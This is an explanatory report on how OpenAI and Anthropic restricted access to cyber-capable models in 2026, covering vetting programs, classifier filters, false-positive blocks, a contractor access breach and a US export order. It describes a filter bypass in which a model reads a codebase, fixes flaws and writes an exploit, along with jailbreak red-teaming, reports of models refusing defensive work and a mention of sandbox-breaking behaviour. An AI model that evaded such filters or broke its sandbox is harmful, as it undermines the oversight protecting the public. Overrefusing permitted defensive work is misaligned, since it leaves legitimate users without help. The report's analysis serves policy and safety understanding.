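On September 1, OpenAI announced that its next general-purpose model, Astra, was the first it had rated "Critical" in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the rating meant that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI decided to sell Astra widely but restrict its most advanced security capabilities.

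A small group of testers got those capabilities first. They included the US government and companies in the trusted access program, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*. OpenAI described the group as people and organisations that protect critical infrastructure but declined to name them, so outsiders cannot tell how consistently it applied that description.

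The general release began on September 3 with selected organisations. OpenAI said Astra would follow within days on ChatGPT's paid plans, its own API, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. The Star's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra model with cyber guardrails* (2026) reported that the first customers were business users in Daybreak and that both their version and the ChatGPT version had cyber safeguards, so early access did not automatically include the model's full capabilities.

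Astra became generally available on Bedrock on September 8. Customers there could use the safeguarded version without joining OpenAI's cyber program. For them, OpenAI had to rely on preventing Astra from answering dangerous requests.

OpenAI tested Astra's refusals with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used classifiers as a further safeguard and made Astra more cautious for accounts it considered high-risk. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work that did not appear to involve security.

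OpenAI had said that Daybreak Blue members would get Astra for more advanced defensive work after the first testers. On November 21, its help page still listed only standard safeguards for them. By November 30, OpenAI had added an exception for Blue members whose organisation also had approval for Red. Almost three months after Astra's release, individual Blue members still had the same safeguards on it as ordinary paying customers. OpenAI required Red approval for reduced refusals on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

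On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers and opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers. It rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" too, and said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that all Red customers would get access to GPT-6 Cyber within weeks, but on November 30 they still needed separate approval for it. The help page gave Bedrock identifiers only for the GPT-5.6 versions, so GPT-6 Cyber had apparently not reached Bedrock.

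OpenAI's November instructions also gave companies more control over which employees got the reduced safeguards. Any employee could start an application, but an administrator had to approve and submit it. After approval, an administrator or workspace owner still had to turn Daybreak on for particular users or API projects. In the Codex app, users also had to switch it on before making a request.

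OpenAI also changed the API defaults. Requests to earlier models had used the highest Daybreak tier available unless the customer specified otherwise. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, another general-purpose model, requests got standard safeguards unless the customer selected a Daybreak tier. This makes accidental use of Daybreak less likely, but an authorised employee who wants to misuse the model can still select a tier.

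### Identity checks or chosen partners

OpenAI's April announcement came a week after Anthropic introduced Project Glasswing with selected partners, and OpenAI argued for a different approach. It wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred clear, objective criteria, such as identity verification and KYC checks, which it could automate over time. Small organisations and public services also need to defend their systems, and a developer that selects each partner by hand may never reach them.

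Models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Forlini, the company tried in July to use Anthropic's models against the attack, but they refused, so it turned to an open-source Chinese model. A defender may not have time to apply for access once an attack has begun, which is a good reason to approve many defenders in advance.

The objection to identity checks is that they reveal little about intent. An honest security tester and a criminal with no record can both have genuine passports, and an applicant can describe a legitimate project and then do something else. OpenAI says on its application page that the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and must work together with its other safeguards.

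Identity checks make members easier to hold responsible. OpenAI can ban a person or sue a company it has identified, which gives anyone with a career or business to lose a reason not to misuse the models. The threat is much weaker against someone using false papers or a hacker protected by their own government.

In August, OpenAI said it had corrected a technical problem in its verification process and removed access from some individual Blue members. It asked them to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. The error had probably let in people who should not have passed, but OpenAI did not say so directly or disclose how many accounts were affected.

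OpenAI's criteria are also less objective in practice than its April argument suggests. Besides identity, the company considers the intended use, the risk, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, all of which require judgement. In August, applicants who failed verification could not try again or appeal, and support staff could not tell them why they had failed.

OpenAI itself selected the customers for its most capable models, much as Anthropic did. It chose Astra's first testers without naming them, and it decided which Red customers got GPT-6 Cyber. Its wider program was open to far more applicants, but it mainly offered access that left the model's own refusals in place. Some security researchers complained to TechCrunch that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage, because attackers could use openly published models with the safeguards removed.

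## Anthropic's named partners, April to June 2026

Anthropic began Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, a week before OpenAI added the higher levels to its program for verified defenders. Anthropic had trained a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to put on general sale. It gave the model to organisations it had chosen, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything as capable. Security professionals could not join just by proving their identity.

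### Who got the model, and why so few

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven partners. AWS, Google and Microsoft run the cloud platforms that host Claude. Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products. The others are Apple, the chip maker Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software.

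Anthropic also admitted over 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software infrastructure, but its announcement did not name them. Some were identified when results were reported. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them as high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model.

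Members could scan their own systems and open-source code. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

At launch, Anthropic described its choice of members only in general terms, saying it wanted organisations whose systems made up a large part of what attackers around the world could target. There was no public application form. Dora, a blogger for the AI company WaveSpeed, spent about forty minutes looking for one and found only a line in Anthropic's documentation saying that access was by invitation. The announcement offered a way to apply only to maintainers of open-source software, who could request access through a separate program, Claude for Open Source.

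Anthropic held the model back mainly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks of testing, it had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's developers don't know about. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had hit five million times without catching the problem. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance and also wrote many of the exploits.

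Anthropic chose not to sell the model to everyone because it had no safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous answers. Its *System Card* (2026) states that the decision did not come from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for severe risks from its models. The policy would have allowed Anthropic to sell the model to everyone. Anthropic planned to try new safeguards first on a Claude Opus model that posed less risk.

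### How the allow-list worked on three clouds

Members could use the model through Anthropic's API, Bedrock, Foundry or Google's Vertex AI (since renamed Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform). A company that already ran its systems on one of these clouds could use the model there, but someone first had to give its account access.

AWS used an allow-list and told customers that their account team would contact them if their organisation was on it (*Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026). It gave priority to companies critical to the internet and to open-source maintainers whose software affects hundreds of millions of users. In *Claude Mythos Preview*, Gerstenhaber (2026) announced a private preview for "a select group of Google Cloud customers" but didn't give selection criteria.

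Microsoft was the clearest about who made the decision, telling Foundry customers that access was "granted solely at Anthropic's discretion", with priority for defensive security work.

AWS's role in choosing who got access is less certain. Its security chief, Amy Herzog, wrote in *Building AI defenses at scale* that AWS had "also given early access to a select group of AWS customers". AWS may have picked those customers, or only switched on accounts that Anthropic had approved. Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview for Glasswing members in June, and Anthropic told customers interested in the new model to contact their account team at Anthropic, AWS or Google Cloud. Staff at the two platforms therefore at least received requests, even if Anthropic had the final say.

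It is also unclear what the platforms put on their lists. AWS spoke of organisations, but a large organisation can have many AWS accounts, and AWS did not say in its announcement whether all of them would get the model. Google may have approved individual projects for Mythos Preview rather than whole companies. A project is Google's unit for grouping a customer's cloud resources. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from one user's post about a different Claude model. In *Request allowlist access for claude-opus-5 (Vertex AI)*, Carlos_Rossi_Souto asked on Google's developer forum for access to that model and gave the ID of a single project. The project could already use another Claude model, but requests for this one returned a "not found" error.

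Customers who were not on the list could still read about the model. AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a public page in the Bedrock documentation, gives the model's identifier, the one region where it ran and sample code for calling it. A September copy of the page adds a second region, Melbourne, and still describes access as gated. Microsoft's *Claude Mythos Preview (gated research preview)* (2026), a public catalogue entry, includes test scores and a sample request with its answer. These details could be public because the platform checks the account that sends a request, and knowing the model's name does not help an account without approval.

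Once an organisation had access, it decided which of its employees could use the model. On Foundry, someone with the Contributor or Owner role over the relevant part of the customer's Azure account had to set the model up. On Google Cloud, the customer's own administrator gives users permission to use other developers' models. Neither procedure requires Anthropic or the platform to approve individual employees. The bank that applied for OpenAI's model on Bedrock also decided for itself which employees could use it.

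Microsoft did restrict how those employees logged in. Ordinary Claude models on Foundry accept API keys, but Mythos Preview accepted only logins through Entra ID, Microsoft's system for managing a company's logins. A customer could therefore link requests to a person or program in its own directory, and remove one's access without affecting the rest. Someone could still steal access, because a program can log in to Entra ID with a stored secret, which can be copied. AWS's sample code for the model, by contrast, used a long-term API key, which works for anyone who has it.

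Microsoft also barred Cloud Solution Provider subscriptions, which customers buy through a reseller, from using any Claude model on Foundry. At the time, only customers with enterprise agreements could use Claude there.

### Partners with customers of their own

An allow-list controls which organisations get the model, but not how they use it for their customers. Several Glasswing partners had many customers.

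AWS ran the model on its own critical code and found further improvements to make, even though AI tools already reviewed that code continuously. It also let selected customers use the model through its platform for their own security work. Other AWS customers benefited only indirectly, from safer AWS services.

It was less clear whether security vendors could use the model on their clients' systems. Anthropic expected partners to work on tasks such as finding flaws in code, testing programs without their source code, securing endpoints (the laptops, phones and servers on a network) and penetration testing. A company like CrowdStrike does some of this work for clients. But Anthropic also wrote that partners would use the model on "their foundational systems", which suggests each partner's own products and infrastructure. According to the system card, the partners' terms allowed only defensive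 cybersecurity work. Anthropic's ordinary usage policy also applied.

Under the narrow reading, a vendor can use the model to repair its own products, and its clients get the repairs in the next update. Under a wider reading, it could also use the model on a client's network, or even build it into a product that clients use themselves. Anthropic did not say in its launch announcement which reading applied. OpenAI addressed the question in its own addendum in August, barring customers from selling or sharing its model's capabilities without its written consent.

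The number of people who can send requests depends on what a vendor is allowed to do with the model. If it may test only its own code, the end users are its own staff and programs. If it may sell a service built on the model, the end users could include employees of thousands of companies that Anthropic has never examined.

Vendors had a commercial reason to want the wider reading. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, wrote that shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and five other security companies fell by 5% to 11% in March, when Fortune revealed that the model existed. Investors feared that such models would reduce demand for traditional security products. A vendor that could offer the model to its clients would have had a way to reassure them.

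### The reported access through a contractor

Two weeks after the launch, Bloomberg News reported that a small group of outsiders had been using Mythos Preview without permission. The Next Web dates the report to April 21. The group shared information about unreleased AI models on a private channel. Its members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof of their access.

According to Fortune's (2026) summary of Bloomberg's report, one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had used the model continuously since its release and could still use it when Bloomberg published. It had not used the model for cyberattacks, though this claim is presumably based on what its members told Bloomberg.

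In response, Anthropic said on April 22 that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*. It said it had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its vendors or affected its own systems. Anthropic did not confirm that the outsiders had used the model, but the live demonstration makes it likely that they had.

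If so, the problem lay with people inside an organisation that already had access. In Bloomberg's account, that organisation was a supplier to Anthropic, not a cloud customer that got past an allow-list or a customer of a partner, so vetting Glasswing's members more carefully would not have prevented what happened.

Only about 50 partner organisations had the model, and Anthropic had strong reasons to watch its use closely. Yet if Bloomberg was right that the group still had access on April 21, Anthropic had either failed to notice two weeks of regular use or failed to stop it.

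### Indian firms ask to join

Many companies outside the project feared that attackers would soon have similar models while they themselves had no way to prepare. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported on April 17 that the payment companies One97 Communications, Razorpay and Pine Labs were among those pressing Anthropic to let them test their systems with the model. One97 had an urgent call with Anthropic about access.

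Nasscom, the trade association for India's technology companies, wrote to Anthropic asking it to include Indian firms. Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Security Concerns*, which cites the Economic Times for the letter, reported that early access had gone to around 40 companies, mostly in the United States and none in India. Anthropic had named only the eleven launch partners in its launch announcement, so outsiders could not check the report against it.

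The case for including India rested on security as well as fairness. Vision IAS's *India Seeks Fair Mythos Access* (2026), which summarises press coverage of the dispute, describes India's absence as a gap in the security of critical infrastructure worldwide. Nasscom argued that its members' participation would strengthen defences globally. The Indian government told its cybersecurity agencies and the financial sector to secure systems such as power grids and telecom networks. The Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access* reports that the government also held talks with the US government and Anthropic about early access for Indian companies.

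How much an excluded company loses depends on whose software it runs. When a Glasswing member finds a flaw in Linux, everyone who uses Linux can install the fix, including a payment company in India. But that company also runs its own code, which no Glasswing member has reason to scan. If attackers get a similar model first, they may find the flaws in that code before the company does.

Anthropic presented the small group as a starting point. It lacked adequate safeguards and so had to trust each user, and it expected other developers to have similar models before long, so it began with the software that the most people depend on. It also suggested that an independent body of public and private organisations might eventually be best placed to run such large security projects. That body could make some of these choices instead of Anthropic, but Anthropic gave no date for creating it.

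### The June expansion

On June 2, Anthropic announced that it was extending the project to about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to around 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new members were in more than 15 countries and covered sectors that the first group had largely missed, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Before the expansion, Anthropic had worked with its existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government.

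This time Anthropic gave a more specific criterion, which was that a successful attack on each member's code could be catastrophic. For most members, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of the new members were vendors, meaning companies or non-profits whose code other organisations rely on. The criterion measures the potential damage from an attack but not how well a member controls its own staff, and a company with a hundred million users may well have thousands of employees and contractors.

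To address that risk, Anthropic set separate security requirements that each new organisation had to meet before getting the model. It did not list them in the announcement, so it is hard to judge whether they would have caught a problem like the one Bloomberg reported in April.

Anthropic did not name the new members either, but journalists identified some of them. CyberScoop's sources named Netskope and Rubrik, which sell cloud security and data management to many corporate customers of their own. The Financial Times reported that the military alliance NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The newspaper also named the login provider Okta, Samsung and the bank messaging network SWIFT, according to The Bridge Chronicle's *India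 Gets Access to Anthropic's Mythos Model, Amid Rising Cybersecurity Demand*.

Justin Beals, who runs the security startup Strike Graph, told SiliconANGLE that a controlled release was the right instinct but that "opacity is not a security strategy". He warned that organisations with access become attractive targets, and he wanted them checked continuously, with results that others could verify. Attackers could use a published list to find targets, but secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether Anthropic applies its criterion consistently, and the names soon reached the press anyway.

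Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools, about a thousand times as many as it had admitted to Glasswing. It expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. But it still could not open its own model to everyone because, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built safeguards that were strong and precise enough. In October, it moved Glasswing's members into a larger program that other security teams could apply to join.

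Anthropic offered weaker help to companies still waiting. Its Claude Security product uses generally available models to scan code and suggest fixes. CyberScoop reported that users had patched more than 2,100 flaws with it in three weeks. Trusted security teams could also ask for the tools Anthropic had built to help Glasswing partners find flaws faster.

By June, the model was finding flaws faster than people could report them and write, test and distribute repairs. Partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 possible flaws. Reviewers checked 1,752 of those rated high or critical and confirmed over 90%. More members scanning the same open-source code might therefore have added mainly to the backlog. This is a weaker reason not to admit a payment company, which would scan its own code and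 have its own engineers to repair it.

India got part of what it had asked for. According to Metro Vaartha's *Govt agencies, private companies among Indian entities given access to Anthropic's Mythos*, which cited people familiar with the matter, there were fewer than ten Indian members, including government agencies and private firms. The Free Press Journal reported that neither Anthropic nor the members had disclosed the members' names.

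According to officials cited in MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026), the members came from cybersecurity, telecoms, banking and finance, and did not include India's major IT services companies. These companies build and run software for clients around the world, so they have a good claim to access under a criterion that favours organisations that many others depend on. They are also hard to screen, because their staff work inside many clients' systems and a single approval could bring the model into all of those systems. It is unknown whether this difficulty influenced Anthropic's decision.

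## A safeguarded version for every cloud customer, June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic put a model like Mythos Preview on general sale, a week after writing that it knew of no safeguards strong and precise enough to allow such a release. It now considered its safeguards strong enough, though they were still imprecise. Anthropic admitted at the launch that they were "stricter than would be ideal" and would sometimes block harmless requests.

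Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the timing had a lot to do with the company's greater confidence in these safeguards. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on them, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

### One model under two names

Anthropic released the new model in two versions. Members of Project Glasswing got Claude Mythos 5, which lacks the cyber safeguards. Everyone else could buy the safeguarded version, Claude Fable 5, including through Bedrock, Foundry and Google's platform. Both versions have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its answers, and both cost two-fifths as much as Mythos Preview.

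Fable has extra safety classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, for attempts to copy the model by distillation, and for work on building advanced AI models. When they flag a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer it instead.

Opus 4.8 was much weaker than Mythos 5 in one of Anthropic's hacking tests, where each model had to turn a set of known crashes in an old version of Firefox into working exploits. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. In a separate test of exploit writing, Fable's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, on average after 27 steps out of a possible 300. Fable may therefore do some work on an attack before the classifiers stop it.

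Under Glasswing, Anthropic assessed each organisation once, whereas Fable's classifiers assess every request, whoever sends it. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the classifiers apply to all traffic, including on the cloud platforms, so they also cover requests from the customers of any company that builds Fable into its product there.

InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that Fable's customers had to accept 30-day storage of their prompts and answers, which on Bedrock meant sharing them with Anthropic. Customers also lost access to the model for over two weeks, because a US government order led Anthropic to suspend both versions on June 12. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company kept pairing the two versions in later releases, including the November one.

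### How the filter sorts requests

The cyber filter works in two stages. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity as it processes each conversation. The probe passes anything suspicious to a separate language model that Anthropic trained to recognise misuse, and the filter uses both results to determine whether to block the conversation. The training examples included attacks that Anthropic's automated testers had generated. Anthropic gave more weight to long tasks that a model carries out by itself, because it thought those made widespread abuse possible.

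In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 then answers and the user gets a notice. Software that uses the API gets a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has set up a fallback. A developer building on Fable can therefore choose whether customers get a weaker answer or none, and customers who get an answer may not learn which model wrote it.

After relaunching Fable in July, Anthropic published the four categories its classifiers use to sort cyber requests. The first is prohibited uses, which help attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid. The second, "high-risk dual use", includes penetration testing, writing exploits and finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. Fable should block everything in these two categories. "Low-risk dual use" includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools can find. Fable allows many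 of these requests but blocks a large fraction. The "benign" category covers work such as debugging, installing patches and analysing logs.

Anthropic wrote that a legitimate penetration test differs from a harmful one in its context, meaning "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". It therefore planned to keep blocking high-risk work on Fable until it had better ways to allow access only to people it knew to be trustworthy.

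This limits what Fable offers to companies that Glasswing left out, such as the Indian payment firms. Fable could help them repair known flaws and find some easier ones, but the filter should send requests for the hardest ones to Opus 4.8.

### Checking 200,000 organisations

Anthropic could instead have kept checking organisations and admitted far more of them. A calculation shows why this would have been difficult, though its numbers are illustrative assumptions that nobody has measured.

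Suppose one applicant organisation in 10,000 wants the model for attacks, the check catches 95% of such applicants and wrongly refuses 1% of honest ones, and each review takes four hours. A pool of 200 applicants would be about the size of Glasswing after its June expansion, while 200,000 would be closer to the customer base of the cloud platforms and to the number of users Anthropic thought would need such tools.

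| Applicants | Share of bad actors | Bad actors expected | Bad actors approved | Honest applicants refused | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.001 | about 2 | 800 |
| 200,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 1 | about 2,000 | 800,000 |
| 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.01 | about 2 | 800 |
| 200,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 10 | about 2,000 | 800,000 |

With 200 applicants, there is about a 2% chance that any bad actor applies. The developer wrongly refuses two organisations and could phone both to correct the mistake. One person could do all the reviews in less than half a year.

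If 200,000 customers apply, 20 are bad actors, and one of those 20 gets the model without its cyber safeguards. The developer also refuses about 2,000 honest customers. Fewer than one in 100 of the refused applicants is a bad actor, so staff who handle appeals would spend nearly all their time on honest customers. The reviews would take more than 400 people a full year.

The share of bad actors is the hardest of these numbers to guess. A model known for its hacking skills may attract more attackers than an ordinary business service does, and one attacker can apply under many names, as the operators of the fraudulent Claude accounts did. If the share is one in 1,000 rather than one in 10,000, ten bad actors pass instead of one, while the refusals and the workload hardly change. For Glasswing, the share was probably lower than one in 10,000 because Anthropic picked the members.

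A developer can cut the hours the check takes by automating part of it, as OpenAI did with identity documents, though more bad actors might then pass.

The table also treats each organisation as one person. Suppose that every approved organisation lets ten employees use the model, that one employee in 10,000 would misuse it, and that thieves steal a working credential from one approved organisation in 1,000 each year. The developer approves about 198,000 of the 200,000 applicants. Although only one bad organisation passes the check, the approved organisations would have about 198 employees who would misuse the model, and would lose about 198 credentials a year.

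In the small group of 200 applicants, the expected number of dishonest employees is 0.2, again about 200 times the expected number of bad organisations approved. On these assumptions, checking organisations more strictly would hardly reduce the total risk, even in a programme as small as Glasswing. The developer would gain more by limiting the number of users, securing their logins and monitoring how they use the model. The access to Mythos Preview that Bloomberg reported in April was the kind of problem these measures are meant to address.

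### Legitimate work that the filter blocks

A filter doesn't require four-hour reviews, but it misclassifies some requests. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks, and it hides wide variation among users. For example, an accountant might never see a block, while a penetration tester might find the model almost useless for work. Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained the safeguards were too broad.

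Many of the mistakes occurred because Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It calls these requests the "safety margin" and made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

The margin was widest in biology, where Anthropic at first blocked almost everything. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic retrained the classifier over the following weeks. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported on August 7 that the retraining had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Users could then get more answers about symptoms or lab results.

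Professional biologists still could not use Fable for much of their work, because it blocked requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules. Anthropic gave the blood-pressure drug captopril as an example of why these requests are hard to judge. To develop it, scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. Someone looking for a poison might ask similar questions, and a skilled attacker would try to disguise a dangerous project as this kind of research.

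Programmers also lost some help. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) pointed to Anthropic's own results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it released on September 1. Fable lost 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cyber safeguards triggered on tasks unrelated to security. Since the two versions have the same weights, this is an unusually clean measurement of how much the filter lowers performance.

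Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of such interruptions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). With Fable 5.1, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session.

Fable 5.2 reduced the blocks again in November. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. A user who got the full cyber reduction from both releases would see roughly one-sixth as many cyber blocks as before the two releases.

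In early testing, Anthropic measured the 55% fall on its chat website and its own programming and office tools. Customers on Bedrock or Foundry may use the model differently, so the fall there could be larger or smaller. The percentage doesn't show how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes. Fewer blocks could mean the filter misses more of the dangerous requests, although Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

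### Ways around the filter

Before the launch, outsiders invited by Anthropic spent over 1,000 hours looking for jailbreaks. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous answers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule such methods out, and aimed to make them so slow and expensive that it could detect attackers before they used one on a large scale.

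Within days of the launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past part of the filter. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

A bypass can do more widespread damage than a mistaken approval. Approving a bad organisation gives the model to that one organisation, whereas any customer on any platform can try a published universal jailbreak, including people who would never have passed an identity check. However, the developer can update the filter for everyone at once, while it has to find bad customers one by one.

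Many bypasses are much less serious than that. In July, Anthropic proposed a scale that rates a jailbreak partly by how much it adds to the tools attackers already have. It gave the example of a jailbreak that reveals Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. Such a jailbreak would have been serious just before the flaw became public in December 2021, but it would now rate zero because every security scanner detects the flaw. The scale's other criteria are how many kinds of attack the jailbreak works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find.

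### What each method needs to know about the user

To approve an organisation for Mythos, a developer needs to know who owns it, what it will use the model for and how well it controls its staff. This vetting takes time, but it is the only one of the two methods that can allow dangerous work that is done for good reasons. For example, a security company with permission to attack a client's network needs answers that Fable should withhold from everyone.

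Fable makes the most sense for customers who don't need those answers. A retailer that wants to analyse its sales can use nearly all of the model's ability without waiting for approval. The cloud provider doesn't have to pass on the names of the retailer's employees, but the filter does need the content of their conversations. It still has trouble with an attacker who divides a project into harmless-looking requests or spreads it over several accounts. Noticing the connection would require someone to compare many requests and know which accounts belong together.

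Anthropic also planned to combine the two methods by lifting safeguards in one field at a time. Approved biologists would get the model with its biology safeguards removed but its cyber safeguards still on, so someone approved by mistake would not also get its hacking abilities. For cybersecurity, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic was working on a more standardised program to give vetted users Mythos 5, but that Penn said in June there was no clear timeline.

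## The order to exclude foreign nationals, June and July 2026

Three days after Claude Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to it or Mythos 5. Anthropic chose its Mythos customers by organisation and filtered Fable's traffic by content, and neither method identified users' nationalities. The company switched both models off for everyone, and most customers had no access to either model for 18 days.

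### The warning from Amazon

The order came after Amazon researchers found a way past part of Fable's filter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. On June 30, Anthropic explained that Fable had found several vulnerabilities this way and had written code to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models and said that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that even its own Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit. If so, the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and wanted its model back on sale.

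How the findings reached the government is less certain. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026) cites one unnamed person, who said that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who had raised concerns with senior officials that week. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* summarizes a fuller account from The Wall Street Journal, which also cited unnamed people. In that account, Jassy shared the findings with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials, and security experts checked them before the government acted.

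Amazon did not confirm any of this. It told Reuters that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. In July, a House committee asked about Jassy's role when questioning Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

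Anthropic has confirmed that the Amazon researchers' report exists and that the government knew about it before issuing the order. Accounts of Jassy's part still come from unnamed sources.

Amazon sold Fable on Bedrock, was an investor in Anthropic, and was a partner in Project Glasswing. Warning the government put its sales and the value of its investment at risk, so a commercial motive is not obvious, although Amazon also sells competing models. For developers, the episode means that the company hosting their model may also test it and take the results to the government. Amazon's researchers apparently found the bypass with prompts they wrote themselves, and nothing made public suggests that they found it by reading customers' prompts.

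### From the shutdown to the return of Fable

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). News Times (2026), drawing on a copy Bloomberg later obtained, reported that Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. The letter covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and gave no reasons.

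The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, who had been the White House's lead official on AI and by then co-chaired Trump's council of science advisers, wrote the next day that officials had acted "reluctantly". He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that it believed the order was a misunderstanding.

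AWS had been gradually opening Fable to all Bedrock accounts and offering Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted customers. InfoQ reported that on June 12 AWS added a note to its launch post saying Anthropic had asked it to revoke all users' access to both models. Lutnick had written to Anthropic, so AWS received the order as a request from Anthropic.

Two weeks of talks followed, in which Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Anthropic described the partners as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and all were US organisations. The letter did not mention any change for Fable.

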